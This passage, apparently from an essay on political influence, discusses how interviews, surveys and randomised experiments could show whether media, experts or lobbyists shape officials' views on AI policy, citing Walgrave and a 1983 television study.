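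Interviews with officials could show whether a particular article or adviser changed someone's mind. *Again, the Almighty Mass Media* (Walgrave, 2008) used surveys to study the media's power over politics, and a researcher could ask the officials who write AI policy similar questions. Their answers would need checking against diaries and emails, because most ministers would rather credit a scientist than a headline or a lobbyist. For AI policy, the nearest substitutes for such interviews are Sunak's speech and Burnham's announcement, which both credit experts or developers instead of the press.

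The most direct test would be an experiment that gave legislators the same warning about AI, randomly attributed to a chief executive, a professor or a campaigner. A 1983 study came close, though it was not about AI. It found that policymakers who had watched a television report considered its subject more important, and government action on it more urgent, than they had before.
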